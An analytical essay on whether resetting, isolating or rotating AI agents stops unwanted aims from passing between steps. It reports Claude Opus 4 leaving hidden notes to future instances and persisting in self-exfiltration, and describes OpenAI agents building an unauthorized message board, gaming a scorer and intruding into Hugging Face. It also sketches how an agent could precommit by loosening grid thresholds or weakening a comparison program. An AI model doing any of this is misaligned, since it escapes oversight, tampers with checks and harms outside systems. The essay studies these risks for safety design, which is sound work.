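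Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share an estate. The eldest decides how to divide each year's income, and everyone knows he will die next and another brother with different favourites will take over. He can set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or give more to his favourites while he is in charge.

An agent that expects a reset is in an easier position than the eldest brother. If the next instance has the same long-range aim, it needs only information to continue the plan, so a plain note is enough. Rotating models or redrawing the objective comes closer to Strotz's problem, because the next instance may have a different aim. The grid agent could then precommit by installing a program that loosens the thresholds every night. The program would run whether or not a later instance found it or agreed with it, so only two of the four conditions would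 still have to hold. Or the agent could plan consistently by adding a test that fails whenever the thresholds are strict. A later instance assigned to make all the tests pass would then loosen the thresholds for its own reasons.

Strotz thought people would precommit far more often if they were less uncertain about their future wants and opportunities. An agent that cannot predict its successors' tasks has a similar reason not to precommit. It also has no reason to prepare for a reset it does not expect.

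There is some evidence from real models about both writing such notes and following them. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, as having seen an early version of Claude Opus 4 leave hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. The forum post *notes on claude 4 system card* adds, from Anthropic's safety report, that the prompts invited this kind of reasoning and that the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. The software developer Simon Willison quotes another passage of that report, according to which Claude Opus 4 would generally continue trying to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers once it believed it had already started. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, since in these cases the apparent user was a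 past instance of the model.

### Copies that agree without a message

If every step runs on the same weights, an agent may not need notes to stay consistent. Suppose that ten instances can each make a small change at a loss of 1 unit. Together the changes are worth 100 units to an aim that all ten share, but only if all ten instances make them. An instance that regards the other nine as independent may hold back, because its change is wasted if even one of them does. But it can also reason that the others are copies of itself in the same position and will reach the same conclusion. The choice is then between all ten acting, for a net gain of 90 units, and none acting. It therefore makes the change, and so do the others, without exchanging any message that a developer could delete.

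Similar reasoning could help copies choose where to leave notes and where to look for them. If a writer and a reader each pick one of ten places at random, they pick the same one 10% of the time. If their shared weights give them the same favourite place, and each picks it 70% of the time, they match about half the time.

One objection is that an instance's decision does not cause the others' decisions. An agent that counts only the effects of its own action will treat the other nine choices as fixed, and will make the change only if it expects the other instances to make theirs anyway. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is correct, and nobody knows which one a trained model would adopt in such a case.

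Copies at different steps also read different files, and their output is usually partly random, so they may not all act the same way. If each of the ten instances independently has a 90% chance of making the change, all ten make it only about 35% of the time. The argument also assumes that the copies share a goal that extends beyond their own steps.

A copy also cannot learn what actually happened earlier from shared reasoning alone. It might work out what its predecessors would have tried to do, but it has to look at the files to find out whether they had made the seventh change before the developer reset the agent. Shared weights therefore make notes more effective but do not fully replace them. If a copy can work out the rest of a plan for itself, the trace may need to contain only a single bit, like the cart's. A different model would be less likely to fill in the gaps in the same way,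 which is one advantage of rotation.

### The message board at OpenAI

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI built a shared memory that nobody had given them. The company was training and testing agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and it meant to keep most of them apart. Many could nevertheless reach the same internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report from OpenAI give this sequence of events:

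| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the service, asking other agents to upload it |
| May 13 | Other agents began to find such notes, which gradually grew into a message board |
| July 4 | Heavy use by agents put the service out of action |
| July 5 to 8 | OpenAI secured and rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed its tests |
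| July 8 | Agents started a new board in another part of the service |

An internal team at OpenAI had seen some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled the outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. Their rebuild therefore removed the board unintentionally, and agents could still write new notes. It also left the model's weights unchanged. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board ran on a model that had trained while the old board existed. Unauthorized communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model, so the weights may have retained the habit after the messages were deleted.

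According to OpenAI, unauthorized communication often started when one agent left a note or file in an outside system as external memory. Other agents noticed it and realized they could use the same place to work together. On this account, the first agent need not have cared about any successor. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from exercises in which it had trained agents to cooperate openly.

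Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the second board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the board began when an agent asked for help with a task it had found impossible. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the board could become large even if only a small share of them found it.

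### How agents with different tasks came to share aims

The agents on the board were taking a cybersecurity test in which many had different tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents soon focused on the automated scorer, which they had in common. They divided up the work of finding a general way to make it pass an impossible task. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They had misunderstood the scorer, and their efforts did not improve their results.

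A shared evaluator can align steps that have no contact with each other. Here, the board also let the agents divide the work and build on earlier results. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. Such resources help with almost any goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

Wijk and colleagues report that agents usually shared their discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task. Some gave up their remaining chance of success to obtain information that only others could use. An AI system sorted the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the intrusion, counting some agents under more than one reason. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The simple model in which a short-sighted agent never writes for a successor therefore fails to predict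 what these agents did, even though their training had rewarded them for completing tasks.

Agents often followed what they read. One paused after noting that its instructions did not cover real outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and continued. During the main phase of the intrusion, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% quickly joined in.

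OpenAI describes other agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. One of them reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and it complied when a second agent vetoed the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

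### Parallel agents and successive steps

Most of these agents were running at the same time, so they could ask questions, correct misunderstandings and repeat a request until another agent answered. An instance cannot do this with a predecessor that has already stopped. Notes between parallel agents also only need to last minutes or hours. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can find and follow each other's notes, but weaker evidence that they can pass an aim along a chain of separate steps.

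Some of the evidence concerns one agent taking up another's work. About ten hours after the second board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer skipped work that the file listed as done and went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had at some point received assignments that traced back to the newcomer. The two agents overlapped in time, but the file served the same purpose as a handoff between sessions.

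The agents' virtual computers sometimes restarted without warning, and some agents also seem to have copied their notes to the board so that they could recover them. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier group had developed. Wijk and colleagues did not study this later group in detail, but it is the closest case in the incident to one generation of agents learning from what an earlier one had left behind.

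The agents sometimes arrived at the same idea separately. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. Other agents then copied the idea. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, and shared weights should produce coincidences like this, but both agents were also dealing with the same crowded board, which may have prompted the idea.

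The conditions of the test made all of this more likely. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and many agents had impossible tasks and budgets that lasted for days. In a later test, a model running with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product compromised infrastructure less than a hundredth as often in some cases. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they found a number of errors in those agents' work.

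OpenAI has since begun moving its agents into more isolated sandboxes, which makes it harder for one agent to leave a note where another will find it. It is also training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, so an agent that finds a note is less likely to follow it.

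## What the measures cost in useful work

Isolating agents makes it harder for them to pass on an unwanted aim, but it can also cut off information that later steps need. The amount of useful work lost depends mainly on the task.

Suppose an online shop has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one in 200 steps. Each step copies one table, converts it to the new format and compares the result with the original. A fresh instance can do this for most tables using only the table and its instructions. But the old system left an account's closing date blank if the account was still open, and an engineer explains this only at step 12. Thirty later tables contain the same date. Instances without the explanation have to guess whether a blank means "open" or "unknown". If each guesses right 80% of the time, about six of the 30 tables will be wrong, and the chance that all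 are right is about 0.1%.

### What a newcomer has to be able to see

A long task can still be done when its steps are disconnected if the current state a newcomer can see contains everything the next step needs. Let h be the full history of the work and s the state a newcomer can see. The condition holds if the best next action given h is also the best given s alone.

A puzzle with a known procedure meets this condition because the position on the board determines the next move, but a research project usually doesn't. A newcomer can see from the records that a laboratory stopped using a chemical in March, but also needs to know whether the chemical contaminated the samples or ran out. A developer can often fix this by adding the missing information to the state, and in the migration, one line about blank dates would be enough.

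### A million steps with almost no context

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that disconnected work can complete a very long task if the task is suitable. In it, a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 - 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

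A separate agent handled each move. It received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. Under the strategy, the agent moved the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved that disk. Otherwise, it made the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. An agent at move 800,000 therefore needed no other information about earlier moves.

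The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model even then, and its shorter answers were wrong about once in a thousand. At that rate a single chain of answers would typically fail after about a thousand moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore drew several answers for each move and accepted the first one to lead every other by three votes. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

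p^k / (p^k + (1-p)^k),

where k is the required lead. If errors are also independent, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is:

| Error rate per answer | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 34% | 99% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

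To keep errors independent, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy fell to about 90% once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. One move still needed 18 votes, but the system completed the puzzle without an error.

A known procedure made this possible. Cognizant's AI lab led the work, and the company's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes it as carrying out a known plan and leaves creative reasoning for later. People had already found the strategy and divided the task into steps with one right answer each, so votes could converge. In a preliminary extension, agents split multiplication problems into parts themselves. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication also has well-known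 procedures.

Meyerson and colleagues expect such small steps to improve safety, because an agent with a narrow view is easier to isolate and audit, and running several agents independently on each step makes collusion harder. However, their design hardly reduces consistency between steps. Every agent's instructions contain the same strategy, and voting removes the random mistakes that would otherwise interrupt it, so the system would have carried out a harmful strategy just as reliably.

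### Steps that need a look ahead

Voting fails when a model is usually wrong about a particular step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places through slides and jumps. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves, about as many as the migration has steps. Although the instructions again included the full strategy, there were a few moves that the model o4-mini got wrong more than half the time. If a model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, a vote with a required lead of three picks that answer only 23% of the time, and a larger required lead reduces that chance further.

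The remedy restored a little of the connection between steps. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The system then voted on what these predictions implied for the current move, which could reveal a wrong move through the contradictions it caused later.

| Pieces on each side | Isolated steps with voting | With the look ahead |
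|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% solved | 100% solved |
| 12 | 16% solved | 56% solved |
| 13 | 0% solved | 76% solved |

The newer GPT-5.2 ran into similar steps with 15 pieces on each side. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests that adding another model could help the work as well as safety.

In the migration, three instances could convert each table separately, and the shop could accept a result only when they agree. That would catch random slips, but it would not help with the blank dates if most instances read a blank as "unknown".

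### Programmers in a relay

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split difficult thinking into small independent tasks, ran a relay experiment with volunteers from September to November 2018. Each volunteer had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming problem before passing the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

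In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often relays work, because fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, the programmers had little practice at dividing up work, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

The longest relay chain passed through 41 people without reaching the answer, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that was still there at the end. Every player could see that line, but a ten-minute turn was too short to understand the program and find the fault. Other chains produced long, untidy notes, and one participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same participant made the most progress when the notes listed a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test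 for prime numbers.

Information in the visible state is therefore useful only if a newcomer can absorb it within one step. If reading takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves 20% of the time for work, and a one-hour turn leaves 87%. An AI agent reads much faster than a person, but it still uses tokens and part of its context to catch up. More frequent resets give an agent less time to build on its own earlier steps but increase the share of its effort that goes to catching up.

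### Resets that helped

Developers of AI agents face the same problem when a task outgrows a model's context. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's early solution, from 2025, used one agent to set up the project and others to continue it. According to a summary of a talk at the AI Engineer conference, the first agent turned a request, such as one for a web browser, into a list of features, a progress file, a code repository and a start-up script. Flags recorded which features passed their tests. Each later session could read these files and start on the next feature.

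In a 2026 account of its work on long-running applications, Anthropic explains why full resets became part of this design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Clearing the context and starting a fresh instance with a structured handoff fixed this, whereas compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary and continues the session, did not. Resets helped the model work longer, but they made the software more complex and each run slower and more expensive.

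The newer Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" for that model. With Opus 4.6, the agent that built the application worked coherently for more than two hours without dividing the job into stages.

Agents can also carry out much larger projects with resets. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents at a time wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. He ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks in early 2026, for just under $20,000. Each session started in a fresh workspace with no context, so the agent had to work out what to do from the code, progress files and tests. The compiler had 100,000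 lines and could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The resets did not prevent the agents from writing a large, complicated program, but Carlini did not run the same project without resets, so how much they reduced the agents' useful work is unknown.

Compilers are unusually suitable for this kind of work because they have well-known designs and large test collections, and the agents could compare their output with that of GCC, an established compiler. The compiler expert Chris Lattner called the program "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by Willison. Even so, new features often broke old ones late in the project, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests.

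A reset therefore does not have to reduce capability if there is a good handoff. One practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) attributes the success of such systems to structure: feature lists in a fixed format, enforced tests, work saved in small increments and a script that starts every session with a working application. These make the current state easier for a new session to use.

### What a good handoff can also carry

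The more a handoff helps with open-ended work, the more easily it can carry an unwanted aim. To continue a research project, a new instance needs to know what the previous one was trying to achieve, what it had ruled out and why, and what it planned to do next. The same kinds of sentence can describe a plan to weaken a safety check.

Suppose an agent in the migration finds 400 old records that won't convert and so fail the comparison. It edits the comparison program to ignore them and writes in its handoff, "Skip records that fail to convert, because they are obsolete." Later instances do the same with their own tables. This note has the same form as the legitimate one about blank dates, and a new instance may have no way to tell that only one of them is true.

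A developer can restrict the form of the handoff, but each restriction also limits what work the next instance can continue:

| Form of handoff | Useful information it carries | Unwanted influence it can carry | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Reasons, doubts and plans | Harmful plans, false permissions | Research, design and other open-ended work |
| Fixed fields | Particular facts and decisions | Wrong values, short coded messages | Work whose decisions follow a known pattern |
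| Test results | Which parts work | Pressure to exploit flaws in the tests | Work whose success a program can check |

A free-text summary can lose much of the detail in an agent's session and still preserve its aim. In *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an agent read eight documents on ageing research totalling about 330,000 tokens, and compaction reduced the session to a summary of fewer than 2,800 tokens. Of six details checked, the summary kept all three main facts but none of the three obscure figures from the appendices. It began with the agent's task, followed by what the agent had done and what remained. This was a single run with a harmless task, but developers generally want summaries to preserve goals and next steps, so an unwanted aim would probably survive better than an obscure figure.

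A written handoff file at least lets people look for such an aim. A software developer writing on slhck.info (2026) came to prefer these files to compaction because it was hard to see what compaction had kept or discarded. But if each of the 200 migration steps adds a page, somebody has to read 200 pages, and the note about obsolete records would look ordinary among them.

Fixed fields are easier to check. Anthropic's team stored its feature list as JSON, which uses named fields, partly because its models were less likely to overwrite it. An agent that fills in the fields itself can still hide a short coded message in them. But if ordinary software runs the checks and then sets each migrated table's status, the agent can influence that status only by how well it converts the table.

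Test results leave the least room for passing messages between steps, but relying on them means evaluating every step with the same tests. Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

The wording of an evaluator's criteria can also steer an agent's work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent designed web pages and another graded them over 5 to 15 rounds, both using the same written criteria. The criteria described the best designs as "museum quality", and this phrase pushed the pages towards a particular look, an effect the engineer who wrote it had not fully anticipated.

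### All five measures in one migration

Each of the five measures would affect the database migration differently:

| Measure | What the migration loses | What still connects the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting after each table | Unrecorded knowledge, such as what a blank date means, and time to catch up | The instructions, the data and any changes to the comparison program |
| Limiting memory to a list of conversion rules | Explanations of unusual cases | The rules, including any wrong ones |
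| Using a different model for each table | Uniform habits, such as how to record time zones | The files, the comparison program and the models' common mistakes |
| Drawing a different check at random for each table | Accuracy on whatever the chosen check does not measure | Access to the comparison program, which helps with any check |
| Separating the planner from the executors | Quick responses to surprises | The plan and the comparison program |

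The delay from resets is acceptable here. If each table takes 20 minutes and a fresh instance needs another five to catch up, 200 resets add about 17 hours to a 67-hour job. The memory limit does little harm to the work as long as the list includes the rule about blank dates. It becomes a problem if, for example, accounts from a company the shop bought follow a different rule and the list has no field for exceptions.

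Rotating models is less attractive because each switch reduces the useful work done, and different models may convert similar tables in incompatible ways. The shop would gain more by keeping one model for the conversions and having a model from another developer review the rules.

Randomizing the objective is the measure least suited to this task, because every table has to pass every check. Suppose three checks cover the number of records, the account balances and the dates. If an agent works towards only one of them and has a 90% chance of satisfying each of the others, only about 162 of the 200 tables will pass all three. Running every check takes little computation and avoids the problem. Randomness is more useful for choosing which finished tables a person inspects. If 30 of the 200 tables have the same fault, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 97% of the time.

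Separating planning from execution works well for the ordinary tables, but an executor that finds an unexpected value has to wait for a decision. Ten two-hour waits would delay the shop's work by 20 hours, or less if other executors can continue with unrelated tables.

The migration is still feasible when resets, limited memory and separate planning are combined. An engineer approves the plan and the list of conversion rules. A fresh instance converts each table, with access only to that table, its work order and the rules. Ordinary software then runs all the checks from a place that no agent can change, records the results and deletes the instance's workspace. Instances pass no free text to each other. If one finds something the rules do not cover, it reports to the engineer, who can add a rule after another developer's model has reviewed it.

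With this arrangement, the rule about blank dates reaches all 30 tables that need it. An instance can no longer weaken the comparison program for its successors, and a rule to skip "obsolete" records needs approval from both the reviewing model and the engineer. But a misleading report could still lead them to approve a wrong rule, which would then affect every table it covers. The shop should therefore keep the old database until people have inspected the new one.

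The arrangement also requires the new database to be designed before the migration starts. If the agent had to design it during the migration, its decision at table 5 about how to represent families with shared accounts might determine what it could do at table 150. Later instances would need to know why it made that decision and which alternatives it had rejected. A list of conversion rules could not hold that information, so the developer would have to allow free text or accept worse work.

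### Why the market favours continuity

An old argument about AI products helps explain why few companies will choose disconnection for its own sake. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) considered proposals to build only AI tools that provide information and leave all action to people. Gwern argued that economic competition would undermine this restriction, because agents can act without waiting for a person and can learn more effectively by choosing which data to examine and how to use their computing power.

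Agents have since become ordinary products, and companies compete partly on how long their agents can keep working. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service for long tasks, stores a permanent log of each session outside the model's context. If the software running the model crashes, a new copy can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. The model can also look up earlier details in the log. Claude Code has two memory systems that carry information between sessions, according to He.

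Continuity also takes little work to build. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can make a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. According to Osmani, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes such agents recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

Some of these additions are good for safety. A complete log helps people find out what an agent did, and Managed Agents keeps passwords and access keys away from where the agent's code runs. Separating parts of a system can also make commercial sense. When Anthropic separated the model from its workspace, the median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60%. But this kind of separation leaves the agent's history intact. A developer could keep the full log for human reviewers and withhold it from later instances, although customers could then no longer resume an interrupted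 job exactly where it stopped.

Disconnection that depends on commercial benefits can disappear in a routine upgrade. Anthropic dropped its resets for a newer model, which was sensible engineering because their purpose was not safety. But anyone who had relied on those resets to limit compounding would have lost that protection.

The case for disconnection is strongest where a failure would be very expensive and the work already follows a written procedure. Suppose the migration costs $2,000 and disconnection adds 25%, or $500. If a failed migration would cost the shop $1 million, the extra $500 is worth spending if it reduces the chance of failure by at least 0.05 percentage points. It would not be worth spending on a web page whose worst mistake would cost $100. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much disconnection reduces the risk in real projects. A company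 may ignore losses that fall on others, so customers, insurers or regulators might have to require disconnection.

Breaking consistency between steps is well suited to agents that change payment records, access rights or the safety settings of an electricity grid. Such changes can do lasting damage, and organizations can often specify and check each one in advance. The measure is much harder to apply to an agent that does open-ended research with dangerous applications, because the agent needs to pass its reasons and plans from one step to the next. Competitors who let their agents do so freely are likely to make faster progress.
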